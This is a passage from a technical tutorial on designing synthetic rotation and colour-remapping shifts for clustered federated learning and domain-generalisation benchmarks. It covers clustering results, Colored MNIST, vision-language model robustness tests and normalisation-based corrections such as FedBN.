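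Ghosh and colleagues chose rotation because it gives a "clear cluster structure", and their theory shows why that helps. In linear regression, let $\theta_j^*$ be the true parameters of group $j$ and $\Delta$ the smallest distance between the parameters of two groups. If each starting model $\theta_j$ is within $\Delta/4$ of its target, and some further conditions hold, one round gives with high probability

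$$\lVert \theta_j^{+} - \theta_j^* \rVert \;\le\; \tfrac12 \lVert \theta_j - \theta_j^* \rVert + \text{error floor}.$$

The part of the floor caused by clients picking the wrong group shrinks exponentially with the number of images per client, and faster when $\Delta$ is large compared with the noise. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, but the intuition still applies. If a model trained on upright digits does badly on sideways ones, a client can easily identify the model for its group.

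Quarter turns separate the groups of clients widely, and the usual set-up removes most other difficulties. All clients in a group share the same angle, so none falls between groups. The groups are the same size and contain the same digits, and researchers often give the algorithm the correct number of groups.

### How well methods recover the groups

The design is still common. *DFCA* (2025) uses it with 240 clients, and *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata* (2026) with 100. Researchers usually score the recovered groups with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for a random assignment.

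*Comparative Evaluation of Clustered Federated Learning Methods* (Ben Ali, El-Rifai and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 clients at the four angles. Applying k-means clustering to the weights of the clients' models gave an ARI of 1 on three datasets of digits, clothes and Japanese characters. Accuracy on the digits was 91.8%, against 81.0% for a shared model. IFCA recovered the groups only partly, with an ARI between 0.48 and 0.70. The study also built three subtler groups by thinning the strokes, thickening them or leaving them unchanged. IFCA put all the clients into a single group on two of the three datasets, and the ARI for k-means fell to 0.54 on the Japanese characters. Correct grouping would have improved accuracy little in this test, since a separate model for each true group gained only one point over the shared model on the digits and lost slightly on the characters.

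A larger comparison complicates the idea that rotated groups are easy and real ones hard. *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2025) tests its own method, EMD-CFL, and 16 others on 40 clients at the four angles. It also tests them on PACS, a set of 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, split among 18 clients by style. The table gives the ARI of the methods that assign each client to one group.

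| Method | What it compares | Rotated MNIST | Rotated CIFAR-10 | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMD-CFL | embeddings of images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PACFL | raw images | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| IFCA | losses | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| FedClust | model parameters | 1.00 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| FlexCFL | gradients | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| CFLGP | gradients | 1.00 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| CFL | gradients | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
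| FeSEM | model parameters | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

FedClust, FlexCFL and CFLGP group clients perfectly by style on PACS but fail completely on Rotated CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suspect that distances between parameters become uninformative in networks with millions of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because they used the same network, ResNet-18, for both datasets. On PACS, the models of two clients in the same group were on average 2.7 apart, compared with 24.0 over all pairs of clients. On Rotated CIFAR-10 the two averages were 39.1 and 39.4, so the distances barely reflected the rotation angle. The learning rate was ten times higher on Rotated CIFAR-10, so random differences in training may have outweighed the effect of the angle.

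Grouping clients incorrectly can give worse results than not grouping them. FedClust scored 75.0% on Rotated CIFAR-10, while plain FedAvg scored 90.1%. The average can also hide poor results for individual clients. PACFL came within four points of the best possible average on PACS, but its worst client scored 45%.

The gain from clustering depends heavily on the angles. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* compares four sets of angles on pictures of clothes. A separate model for each true group beat the shared model by 3.6 points for 0° and 180°, by 6.7 points for three angles 120° apart, and by 11.1 points for four angles 90° apart. For 0°, 10°, 180° and 350°, the gap was 7.8 points. The gain also depends on how strong the shared model is. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Novel clustered federated learning based on local loss*, trained FedAvg on Rotated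 MNIST with 1,200 clients for 60 rounds and reached 96.1%, 1.3 points behind IFCA. In the 2020 experiment with 1,200 clients, the gap was 5.5 points.

When the angles are close, it is also unclear what the true groups are. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* counts 0° and 10° as separate groups. Zhang and colleagues count −3°, −1°, 1° and 3° as one group, and their results support this, since FedAvg did as well there as the best clustering on both digits and photographs. Data from real people may have no true grouping. *DFCA* divides 400 writers from FEMNIST, a set of characters sorted by writer, into 3, 4 and 10 groups in turn, but Ghosh and colleagues doubted that FEMNIST has clear groups at all. Clustering can still help even if the groups are unclear: *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (Isaksson, Cöster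 and colleagues, 2026) improved on IFCA by 10.6 points on FEMNIST. The best way to cluster varied with how the clients differed.

A simple way to make the rotation test harder is to draw each client's angle from a normal distribution around its group's angle, and widen the distribution step by step until the groups overlap. The ARI loses its meaning as the groups merge, but accuracy relative to FedAvg remains meaningful.

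### Marks that reveal the angle

Rotating a square image within a fixed frame leaves its corners empty. For an angle between 0° and 90°, the empty share of the frame is

$$\frac{\sin 2\theta}{(1 + \sin\theta + \cos\theta)^2},$$

or 10% at 15°, 15% at 30° and 17% at 45°. Software usually fills the gap with black. This does no harm on MNIST, whose background is black anyway, but on a photograph the black triangles give away the angle. A clustering method could then sort clients by their corners without responding to the content at all. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, used only quarter turns on PACS for this reason, and kept other angles for characters on a plain white background.

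The second mark is blur, because interpolation mixes neighbouring pixels. In the six-domain version of Rotated MNIST, only the 0° domain is not interpolated, so it differs from the rest in sharpness as well as angle. Blur is unlikely to be the main reason for its low score, since the 75° domain is as blurred as its neighbours and also scores low. Rotating test images by some angle and then back would check this directly, because it adds blur without changing the orientation. Blacking out everything outside a central disc in every image, including the unrotated ones, fixes the problem with the corners.

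Quarter turns avoid both marks. Their sines and cosines are 0, 1 or −1, so each pixel lands exactly on another pixel's position. For example, a 90° turn moves the pixel at (20, 18) to (9, 20). But quarter turns allow only four orientations, which brings back the widely separated groups.

### Digits that change their label

A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If the label stays "6", the rotation has changed the right answer for that image, which makes it a concept shift. The six-domain test avoids this problem by stopping at 75°, but the four-group test does not avoid it.

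Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of MNIST. If nobody could tell a rotated 6 from a 9, a shared model would get half of them wrong, adding up to an error of about 10% overall. The FedAvg model of Gu and colleagues had a total error below 4%, so differences in handwriting must usually distinguish the two digits. The remaining ambiguity still favours clustering, since separate models never have to resolve it. Comparing results with and without these two digits would show how much of clustering's gain comes from this ambiguity.

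*The Dynamics of Collapse and Recovery in Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) deliberately uses rotation to create conflicting labels. Ten clients have unmodified characters, and ten have their 6s and 9s rotated by 180° but keep the original labels, so a shape that looks like a 9 is labelled 6 and vice versa. When training began with both groups assigned to the same model, IFCA never ended with two usable models.

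Some digits, such as 0, look much the same upside down. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) uses a Japanese character in its rotation study partly because of such symmetries. The same angle is a severe shift for a 4 but almost none for a 0, so accuracy should be reported for each class.

### When training already contains the rotation

Data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, can remove the shift from a rotation test without anyone noticing. A horizontal flip followed by a vertical flip is a 180° rotation. If training applies each flip at random half the time, clients at 0° and 180° train on the same distribution, and the two groups of Rotated CIFAR are no longer distinct. A paper should therefore specify the flip axis. Ghosh and colleagues mention "flipping" in their CIFAR experiments but not the axis, though the gain from IFCA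 suggests that they flipped only horizontally, which leaves the groups distinct.

Augmentation that includes the test rotations is a strong baseline. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) proposes a method that tries several orientations of a test image and keeps the one that large pretrained models rate as most typical. In one comparison on images rotated in steps of 45°, this method scored 72.1%, augmentation alone scored 72%, and the two combined scored 73.2%.

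Pretraining can bias the test the other way. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) reports that Google's ViT, an image classifier, was trained with random crops and horizontal flips but no rotations. Zhang and colleagues used pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that, for clients with upright images, all the rotated groups looked unusually distant. They suspect that pretraining without rotations is the cause. A pretrained network thus starts with an advantage on the 0° group, which an average over the four groups hides.

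### Rotated images and large pretrained models

Recent tests of vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, show that rotation still causes trouble. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, showed models photographs at the four quarter-turn angles and asked for the angle. They first removed pictures that look alike in several orientations, such as a tabletop seen from above. On a subset of 50 photographs the scores were:

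| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

For each model, the scores for 90° and 270° add up to roughly 100%, about what random guessing between the two angles would give. Further training of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy at 180° to about 80%, but each gain at 90° or 270° came with a loss at the other of those two angles.

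Naming the angle is a different skill from recognising the object. A classifier can label a sideways bus correctly without identifying which way it has turned, and one whose features ignored rotation entirely could not identify this. Qiu and colleagues came closer to testing robustness by showing models two images and asking whether rotating the first could produce the second. With quarter turns, GPT-5.2 accepted 99% of the true pairs of photographs and 85% of the true pairs of sketches, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 85% and 73%. Both models did worse still on handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10° to 90°, with GPT-5.2 accepting 70% of the true pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55%.

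Some of these failures come from the way a model answers. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected every false pair of photographs but also 99.5% of the true ones, so it was answering "no" to nearly everything. Models did better when asked whether both images showed the same object. A rotation test that uses prompts should therefore try several wordings and report errors on true and false pairs separately.

Models often encode information about rotation internally even when they answer questions about it poorly. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) finds that linear regression can recover the orientation from the output of the visual encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports a similar gap in tests of 12 models. The strongest detected nearly every rotation, but when asked for the exact angle, models gave 0°, 90° or 180° in at least 92% of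 cases. A linear readout of their internal features did better than their answers.

The named models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5.2 already scores 99% on photographs rotated by quarter turns, so this test does little to distinguish strong models. Sketches and unfamiliar scripts make a more informative test, and on a plain background they can be rotated by any angle without leaving corners that reveal the rotation.

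## Building a shift by remapping colours

Colour remapping changes the red, green and blue values of an image's pixels by a fixed rule, without moving the pixels as a rotation does. The main design choice is whether the new colours carry information about the label. If a client applies one palette to all its images, the palette can identify the client but carries no information about the class. If the palette depends on the class, as when client C recoloured only its buses, it creates a spurious correlation between colour and class.

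### Colours that carry no information about the label

Farnia and colleagues recolour MNIST digits for 100 clients. Client $i$ draws two random colours, $a_i$ for the background and $b_i$ for the digit, each with three components between 0 and 1, and uses the pair for all its images. A pixel with grey value $x$ becomes

$$x' = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } x \le 10^{-4}, \\ x\,b_i & \text{if } x > 10^{-4}. \end{cases}$$

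Suppose a client draws a blue background, $a = (0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.9)$, and an orange digit, $b = (0.9,\ 0.6,\ 0.1)$. A black pixel becomes $(0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.9)$, and a stroke pixel with value 0.8 becomes $(0.72,\ 0.48,\ 0.08)$. The smallest non-zero value in an MNIST file is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the threshold separates exactly black pixels from all others.

As a side effect, the rule gives every digit a dark outline, because pixels at the soft edges of the strokes become nearly black. For example, an edge pixel of 0.1 becomes $(0.09,\ 0.06,\ 0.01)$. The outline keeps a digit legible even if the client's two colours are almost the same. Two random colours have about a 2.6% chance of being less than 0.2 apart. Blending the colours with $x' = (1-x)\,a_i + x\,b_i$ would remove the outline and make the test harder for clients with similar colours.

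Photographs have no clean background to replace, so they need a rule that works on any pixel. A 3 × 3 matrix that acts on the three colour values is the simplest choice. For the orange bus pixel from the first section, swapping red and blue gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 200 \\ 120 \\ 40 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 40 \\ 120 \\ 200 \end{pmatrix},$$

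while gains of 0.8, 1 and 1.3 on the three channels give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1.3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 200 \\ 120 \\ 40 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 160 \\ 120 \\ 52 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Channel permutations and per-channel gains are both pixel-value affine maps whose large matrix $\Lambda$ repeats the same 3 × 3 block for every pixel. A permutation leaves grey pixels unchanged, so its severity depends on how colourful the picture is. The swap moves the bus pixel by 96% of its own length but does not change the grey road beneath it. Gains tint the road as well, as a wrong white balance does, turning (128, 128, 128) into (102, 128, 166). Three channels have only six orderings, so at most six clients can each have a different permutation, whereas gains can vary continuously.

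Converting the images to greyscale doesn't fully undo a channel swap. The usual conversion weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, so the bus pixel has a grey level of 135 before the swap and 105 after it. A plain average of the three channels is 120 both times.

### Eight clients from three colour adjustments

*Beyond Aggregation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies non-linear adjustments to CIFAR photographs. Each of its eight clients has a different combination of gamma (0.6 or 1.4), hue shift (−0.1 or 0.1) and saturation factor (0.5 or 1.5). Gamma replaces a value $v$ by $255\,(v/255)^\gamma$, so a gamma below 1 brightens the image. Hue is a position on the colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. In common image software, a hue shift of 0.1 is a tenth of the circle, or 36°, and the saturation factor $\kappa$ multiplies each value's difference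 from the pixel's grey level $g$, giving $g + \kappa(v - g)$. With these conventions, the bus pixel (200, 120, 40) changes as follows.

| Operation | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, 0.6 or 1.4 | (220, 162, 84) | (181, 89, 19) |
| Hue, −36° or +36° | (200, 40, 56) | (184, 200, 40) |
| Saturation, 0.5 or 1.5 | (167, 127, 87) | (233, 113, 0), after clipping |

Clients combine all three. If software applies them in the table's order, the client with gamma 0.6, hue +36° and saturation 1.5 gets a lime green bus, (196, 232, 27). The client with the opposite settings gets a dull red one, (126, 45, 59). A different order would give different colours, so a paper should state the order.

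Each setting appears in four of the eight clients, so comparing the average accuracy of those four with that of the other four estimates the effect of one operation. Wang and colleagues also define two weaker versions. The weakest uses gammas of 0.9 and 1.1, hue shifts of 3.6° and saturation factors of 0.9 and 1.1, and its changes are barely visible. Stronger shifts made it easier to tell which client an image came from but harder to classify the image. The design doesn't extend easily to many clients because, as Wang and colleagues note, it is hard to invent many clearly different shifts. To reach 32 clients, they added intermediate settings and an operation that reduces the number of colour levels.

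In these experiments the colours carry information about the label, because the clients have different mixes of classes. In one version no client has more than five of the ten classes. The colours reveal the client, which narrows the label to at most five options, so a classifier that used only the colouring could reach at least 20% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. The test images come from the same clients with the same mixes, so the shortcut works in the test too. A designer who wants uninformative colours must therefore give every client the same mix of labels. One way to check is to train a small classifier on only the average colour of each image, before and after the remapping, and confirm that its accuracy doesn't rise.

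### Colored MNIST

Some designers want colour to be misleading. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. A network trained on them can learn to classify the landscape, and then fails on a cow on a beach. Colored MNIST turns this into a controlled test with two training domains and one test domain. The recipe for each image is:

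1. Give digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label $y$.
3. Set a colour code $z$ equal to $y$, then flip it with probability 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain.
4. Colour the digit red if $z = 1$ and green if $z = 0$.

A stroke pixel of 0.8 becomes (0.8, 0, 0) in a red digit and (0, 0.8, 0) in a green one.

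The accuracy ceilings follow from the flips. The best prediction from shape alone is the preliminary label, which equals $y$ for 75% of images in every domain. Given only the training domains, the best prediction from colour alone is $y = z$. This is correct for 80% of images in the first training domain and 90% in the second, an average of 85% if the domains are the same size, but for only 10% in the test domain.

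| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Both, averaged | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy from colour alone | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Share of 7s that are red | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 30% |
| Share of red 7s with label 1 | 92% | 96% | 94% | 25% |

Using both shape and colour doesn't raise the training ceiling above the 85% that colour reaches alone. The two features give different predictions on 32.5% of the training images, and colour is right on 65% of those, so the best rule always follows colour. Arjovsky and colleagues report a training accuracy of 87.4% for ERM, above this ceiling, so their network must also have memorised some of the flipped labels.

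The test depends on the label noise. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly, and minimising training error would not favour colour in the long run. The order of the steps matters just as much. If a programmer mistakenly derived the colour from the preliminary label instead of the final one, colour would match the final label for only 65% and 70% of the training images. Shape would then be the better feature, so ERM would pass the test without any special method.

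A method also needs both training domains, kept separate. Within a single domain, where colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and shape 75%, there is no evidence that colour is less reliable. Comparing the two domains shows that the link between colour and label is unstable, because colour's accuracy changes from 80% to 90% while shape's stays at 75%. ERM pools the domains and loses this information.

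On Colored MNIST, random guessing scores 50% and following the colour scores 10%, so a method can greatly improve its test score just by learning less. A score clearly above 75% is suspicious because it requires using the reversed colours. Predicting the opposite of the label that the colour indicates in training is right for 90% of test images, but the training domains give no evidence for that rule.

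DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, uses each of the three domains in turn as the test domain, which makes its average score much easier to raise. When the 90% domain is held out, colour agrees with the label for 80% and 10% of the images in the two training domains, or 45% on average, so shape predicts the label better. When the 80% domain is held out, the average is 50% and colour is useless. Only the split that holds out the 10% domain recreates the original problem, in which colour predicts the label well in training but misleads the model at test time. This largely explains why *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) reports 57.8% for ERM in DomainBed but 14.0% on the original split.

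### Two tests of different abilities

When each client has its own palette, a classifier may fail because it has never seen, for example, a pale digit on a dark green background. Ramé and colleagues call this appearance of related but distinct kinds of image a diversity shift. Colored MNIST has what they call a correlation shift, a change in the link between a feature and the label. The classifier has seen many red 7s and green 7s, but it fails because it learned in training to rely on colour.

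In the terms of the first section, a client's palette is a covariate shift. In Colored MNIST the same picture of a red 7 has label 1 with a probability of 92% or 96% in training and 25% in the test, which makes it a concept shift. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, write the total shift as a sum. For an image $X$, label $Y$ and domain $D$,

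$$I(X,Y;D) = I(X;D) + I(Y;D \mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term on the right is covariate shift and the second is concept shift.

This explains why methods that only make a network's internal features look alike across domains do poorly on Colored MNIST. About half the images are red in every domain, and 65% of 7s are red in one training domain compared with 70% in the other. The feature distributions are already close, so aligning them does little to stop the network from using colour. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching the features separately for each label could work in principle, because the proportion of each label's images that are red differs between domains.

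The two shifts also need different remedies. Converting the images to greyscale removes the misleading colour cue from Colored MNIST, and a network that saw only grey images scored 73.0% in the test, close to the highest achievable score. Greyscale only partly fixes the shift between client palettes, because the digit is darker than the background for about half the clients and lighter for the rest. Training on more random palettes should help with that shift, but more data from the same two training domains would not remove the misleading cue from Colored MNIST.

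Farnia and colleagues unfortunately call their recoloured digits "Colored-MNIST" and cite Arjovsky and colleagues for the dataset, although their colours depend on the client and not on the label. They report accuracies of up to 97%, whereas no method could exceed 75% by shape alone on the original version. A reader can tell whether a paper uses the original version by checking its description for a label flip and a colour that depends on the label.

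### When colour belongs to the class

A classifier can ignore colour on digits without losing accuracy, but it should use colour to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, as with the two bird species in the first section. Shifting the hue of a ripe tomato pixel, (200, 40, 30), by 90° gives (105, 200, 30), a convincing green. Predicting "unripe" is then reasonable, but a test that keeps the old label counts it as an error. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions other tasks where colour matters, including reading test kits and judging the health of vegetation from satellite images.

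Stained tissue is harder because some colour differences are informative and others are irrelevant. Laboratories often use one dye that turns cell nuclei blue-purple and another that turns most other structures pink. The contrast between the two helps pathologists, but the exact shades vary with the laboratory and the scanner. Scaling each colour channel slightly can imitate that variation. Swapping the red and blue channels would turn a pink of (230, 150, 190) into a lilac of (190, 150, 230), making the surrounding tissue look more like nuclei. A useful test changes the shades between clients but preserves the contrast within each image.

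To estimate how much information colour adds to a task, researchers can train and test one model on colour images and another on greyscale images, then compare their performance. If the colour-trained model does worse on greyscale images than the greyscale-trained one, the difference is due to its dependence on colour, not to missing information.

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) provides part of such a comparison on ImageNet. Converting the test images to greyscale reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-34 from 73.9% to 62.4%. A second ResNet-34, trained partly to imitate a model that had learned from an event camera (a sensor that records only changes in brightness), fell from 69.7% to 64.6%. The second network was therefore 4.2 points less accurate than the standard one on ordinary images and 2.2 points more accurate on grey ones, a poor trade-off unless colours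 are unreliable in the intended use. Rotating the hue of the whole image sharply reduced the standard network's accuracy at some angles, while the second network's accuracy stayed much steadier.

### Recoloured images and current models

Models that connect images with text also rely on an object's usual colour. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tests CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names, on 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable in unusual colours. The test pairs each name with nine colours, as in "purple lemon". It starts with 20 web images per phrase, and people removed the irrelevant ones. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP scored 81.0% on the standard test set and 51.3% on the new one. A yellow aubergine, for example, shifted its prediction towards "lemon". Better text descriptions raised both scores by about four points, so they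 did not narrow the gap.

The paper attributes the whole 30-point fall to colour, but its design can't show that colour was the only cause. The pictures were collected from the web, where a search for a purple lemon may return drawings or edited images that differ from ordinary photographs in other ways. Recolouring the original test photographs would separate the effect of colour from those other differences. The CLIP version is also old, dating from 2021.

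ColorBench recolours existing photographs to test 32 vision-language models. It starts from 493 images with multiple-choice questions whose answers don't depend on colour. Software shifts the hue by 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole image, the object the question asks about, or the largest area unrelated to the question. That gives nine altered versions of each image, and people removed images whose changes looked unnatural or were too slight to matter. For the bus pixel, the three shifts give (40, 200, 40), (40, 120, 200) and (200, 40, 200), and the 180° result happens to equal the swap of red and blue.

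A model gets credit for an image only if it answers correctly on the original and on all nine altered versions. Among models with up to 30 billion parameters, scores ranged from 38.7% for LLaVA-OV-0.5B to 83.0% for InternVL2.5-26B. Within the InternVL2.5 family, scores rose with size, from 52.3% at 1 billion parameters to 59.8% at 2 billion, 69.8% at 8 billion and 83.0% at 26 billion. Liang and colleagues also found that asking models to reason step by step improved their robustness. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best current models would do.

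The scoring rule makes these numbers hard to interpret because it mixes accuracy with robustness to colour. A model that gets 83% of the original questions right and never changes its answers scores 83%. A model that answers each of the ten versions correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, scores about the same, although it is more accurate and less consistent. Reporting accuracy on the originals, and then the share of those correct answers that stay correct after each type of edit, would distinguish the two models. Separate results for the three regions would also show whether a model depends on the colour of the object or of its surroundings.

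Hue shifts also change brightness. Shifting pure yellow, (255, 255, 0), by 180° gives pure blue, (0, 0, 255), and lowers the grey level from 226 to 29. Even a model given only greyscale images could therefore fail the test. To isolate the effect of colour, a designer can rotate hue in a colour space that keeps lightness constant, or add a control with the same change in brightness but no change in hue.

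Other tests ask the model to name an object's colour. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) contains 575 pictures of objects in their usual colours and 575 in which software has changed only the object's hue, so that the image contradicts what a model has learned about the object. This method can't recolour white, grey or black objects, which have no hue to shift. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) avoids the problem by colouring in outline drawings, and compares people with models. If a model calls a blue strawberry red in these tests, it has relied on what it learned about strawberries instead of the image. A benchmark should score this error separately from a failure to recognise the strawberry.

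Image-editing models now make such pictures easy to produce, but their output still needs checking. For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 120 of 135 edits to the colour of an animal (89%) passed inspection, compared with 36% of edits that changed the number of objects. The study also includes a control in which the editing model, Gemini, reproduces ordinary source images without changing their content, so that the familiar and altered pictures come from the same generator. Otherwise, a fall in accuracy could be due to traces left by the editing model rather than the new colours.

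## Finding the simple correction that would undo the shift

Before comparing methods on a synthetic shift, a tester should work out which simple correction would undo it. Client B multiplied every pixel value by 0.8 and added 20, so subtracting 20 and dividing by 0.8 restores client A's version, apart from rounding. If only one method in a comparison can make that correction, its higher score may be due to that alone. The correction is also a baseline that takes little compute, and a new method that scores below it has not yet shown a benefit.

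### What an invertible map leaves unchanged

If a map is invertible and the learner knows it, the shift makes the task no harder in principle. The relevant quantity is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a distribution. A classifier reaches it by choosing the most probable label for every image. Write $x' = T(x)$ for the altered image. Since $T$ is invertible, seeing $x'$ is as good as seeing the original, and

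$$P(Y = k \mid X' = x') = P\big(Y = k \mid X = T^{-1}(x')\big).$$

If a transformation can be undone, an image's most probable label is the same before and after it, and so is the chance that this label is wrong. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove this for smooth maps in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, and use it to calculate the exact Bayes error of artificial image distributions built by transforming Gaussian ones.

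If a transformation is not invertible, the Bayes error stays the same or rises. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) gives the example of $f(x) = |x|$, which can map one class onto another. Clipping can do the same on a smaller scale. The lost information does not matter if the transformation only merges images with the same label.

Undoing the shift also requires identifying which map produced each image, but this may be impossible from the image alone when clients are pooled. For example, an upside-down 6 can look like an upright 9, so the lowest possible error on the pool can be higher than on either client separately.

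A low Bayes error doesn't guarantee that a network will come close to it. Theisen and colleagues separate the difficulty inherent in the distribution from the difficulty of having too few examples. An invertible map doesn't change the inherent difficulty, but learning to undo the map can take a lot of data.

### Absorbing the map in the first layer

A fully connected first layer computes $Wx + b$. To give the same output for $x' = \Lambda x + \delta$, it needs new weights and a new bias:

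$$W' = W\Lambda^{-1}, \qquad b' = b - W\Lambda^{-1}\delta.$$

Substituting gives $W'(\Lambda x + \delta) + b' = Wx + b$, so the rest of the network can stay as it is.

In the four-pixel example from the second section, a unit that subtracts the last pixel from the first has weights $(1, 0, 0, -1)$ and gives $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on the original image. With the adjusted weights $(1.33, -0.33, 0, -0.83)$ and a bias of $-0.017$, it again gives $-0.6$ on the distorted image, $(0.34, 0.46, 0.70, 1.06)$. If the file format clips 1.06 to 1, the result is $-0.55$.

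Finding $\Lambda$ is the hard part, because a dense map on CIFAR-10 has 9.4 million entries. Even with matched pairs of original and distorted images, a learner would need at least 3,073 pairs to solve for the map and the offset, and a real client doesn't have the originals. The client could instead compare the covariance of its images with that of other clients, but even exact covariances don't determine the map. If $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$ are the covariance matrices before and after the shift, then every matrix of the form $\Sigma'^{1/2} Q\, \Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns one into the other, where $Q$ can be any rotation in 3,072 dimensions, which leaves about 4.7 million free parameters.

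An ordinary convolution can't absorb a dense map, because it applies the same small filter everywhere. A 3 × 3 filter on three colour channels has 27 weights, while $W\Lambda^{-1}$ would generally need different weights at every position. Convolutions can absorb maps that are the same at every position. Dividing the filter's weights for each channel by that channel's gain undoes the gain, and exchanging its red and blue weights undoes a swap of those channels. Adjusting the bias undoes an offset, except along the border, where many networks pad the image with zeros that never received the offset.

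### Standardising each client's images

A learner can cancel a gain and an offset per channel without knowing either. Let client $k$ change channel $c$ to $x'_c = s_c x_c + t_c$ with $s_c > 0$. If the channel had mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ over the client's images, it now has mean $s_c\mu_c + t_c$ and standard deviation $s_c\sigma_c$, so

$$\frac{x'_c - (s_c\mu_c + t_c)}{s_c\sigma_c} = \frac{x_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}.$$

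Suppose client A's red values have mean 120 and standard deviation 60. The orange bus pixel has a red value of 200, which standardises to $80/60 = 1.33$. If client B has the same photographs, its red values have mean 116 and standard deviation 48. Its version of the pixel has a red value of 180, which standardises to $64/48 = 1.33$.

Common preprocessing code standardises every image with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole training set, which leaves the clients as different as they were. Standardising each client's images with that client's own statistics cancels the shift, but it can also remove real differences. If one client photographs snow and another photographs streets at night, their means differ for reasons unrelated to their cameras. Standardising each image by its own statistics works even for a single image from an unknown camera, but it also erases the image's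 overall brightness and tint.

Batch normalisation does much the same inside a network. It subtracts the mean of each feature channel, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset. FedAvg averages batch-normalisation layers across clients along with all the others. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) leaves them out of the average, so each client keeps its own normalisation and shares the other layers. In its introductory example, two clients fit $y = \cos(wx)$ to inputs that are more spread out at one client than at the other. The inputs differ only in gain, which normalisation cancels.

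After the first convolution, FedBN's batch-normalisation layer cancels offsets and any gain common to the three colour channels, apart from effects at the border. It can't fully cancel separate gains for red, green and blue, because the convolution has already added the channels together. A test with separate gains should therefore include standardised inputs as a baseline as well as FedBN.

Li and colleagues trained five clients, each with 743 images from a different collection of digits. On the house numbers of SVHN, which look least like the others, FedBN scored 71.0% and FedAvg 62.9%. On the other four collections, FedBN scored 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than FedAvg. On object photographs from four sources, it scored 0.5 to 16.2 points higher. On brain-scan data from four medical institutions, it scored higher at three and 2.1 points lower at the fourth. These clients differ in much more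 than gain and offset, so the scores are evidence that FedBN's local normalisation helps with mixed differences, but they don't measure how completely it cancels a known affine map.

A client that joins after training has no normalisation layers of its own. Li and colleagues give it the average of the other clients' learned gains and offsets, and the new client computes the means and variances on its own images. They tested this on two sets of altered digits, one with thinned or thickened strokes and one with swollen or broken strokes. FedBN beat FedAvg by only 1.2 and 1.1 points, which is unsurprising because a thicker stroke is not a change of gain or offset.

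### A separate gain and offset for every pixel

Farnia and colleagues give every pixel value its own gain $s_i$ and offset $z_i$. Subtracting one mean per channel can't remove a pattern that varies across the image. Batch normalisation after a convolution has the same limitation, because it also uses one mean per channel for all positions. For each client, the correction needs a separate mean and variance for every pixel value, which is 3,072 of each for CIFAR-10.

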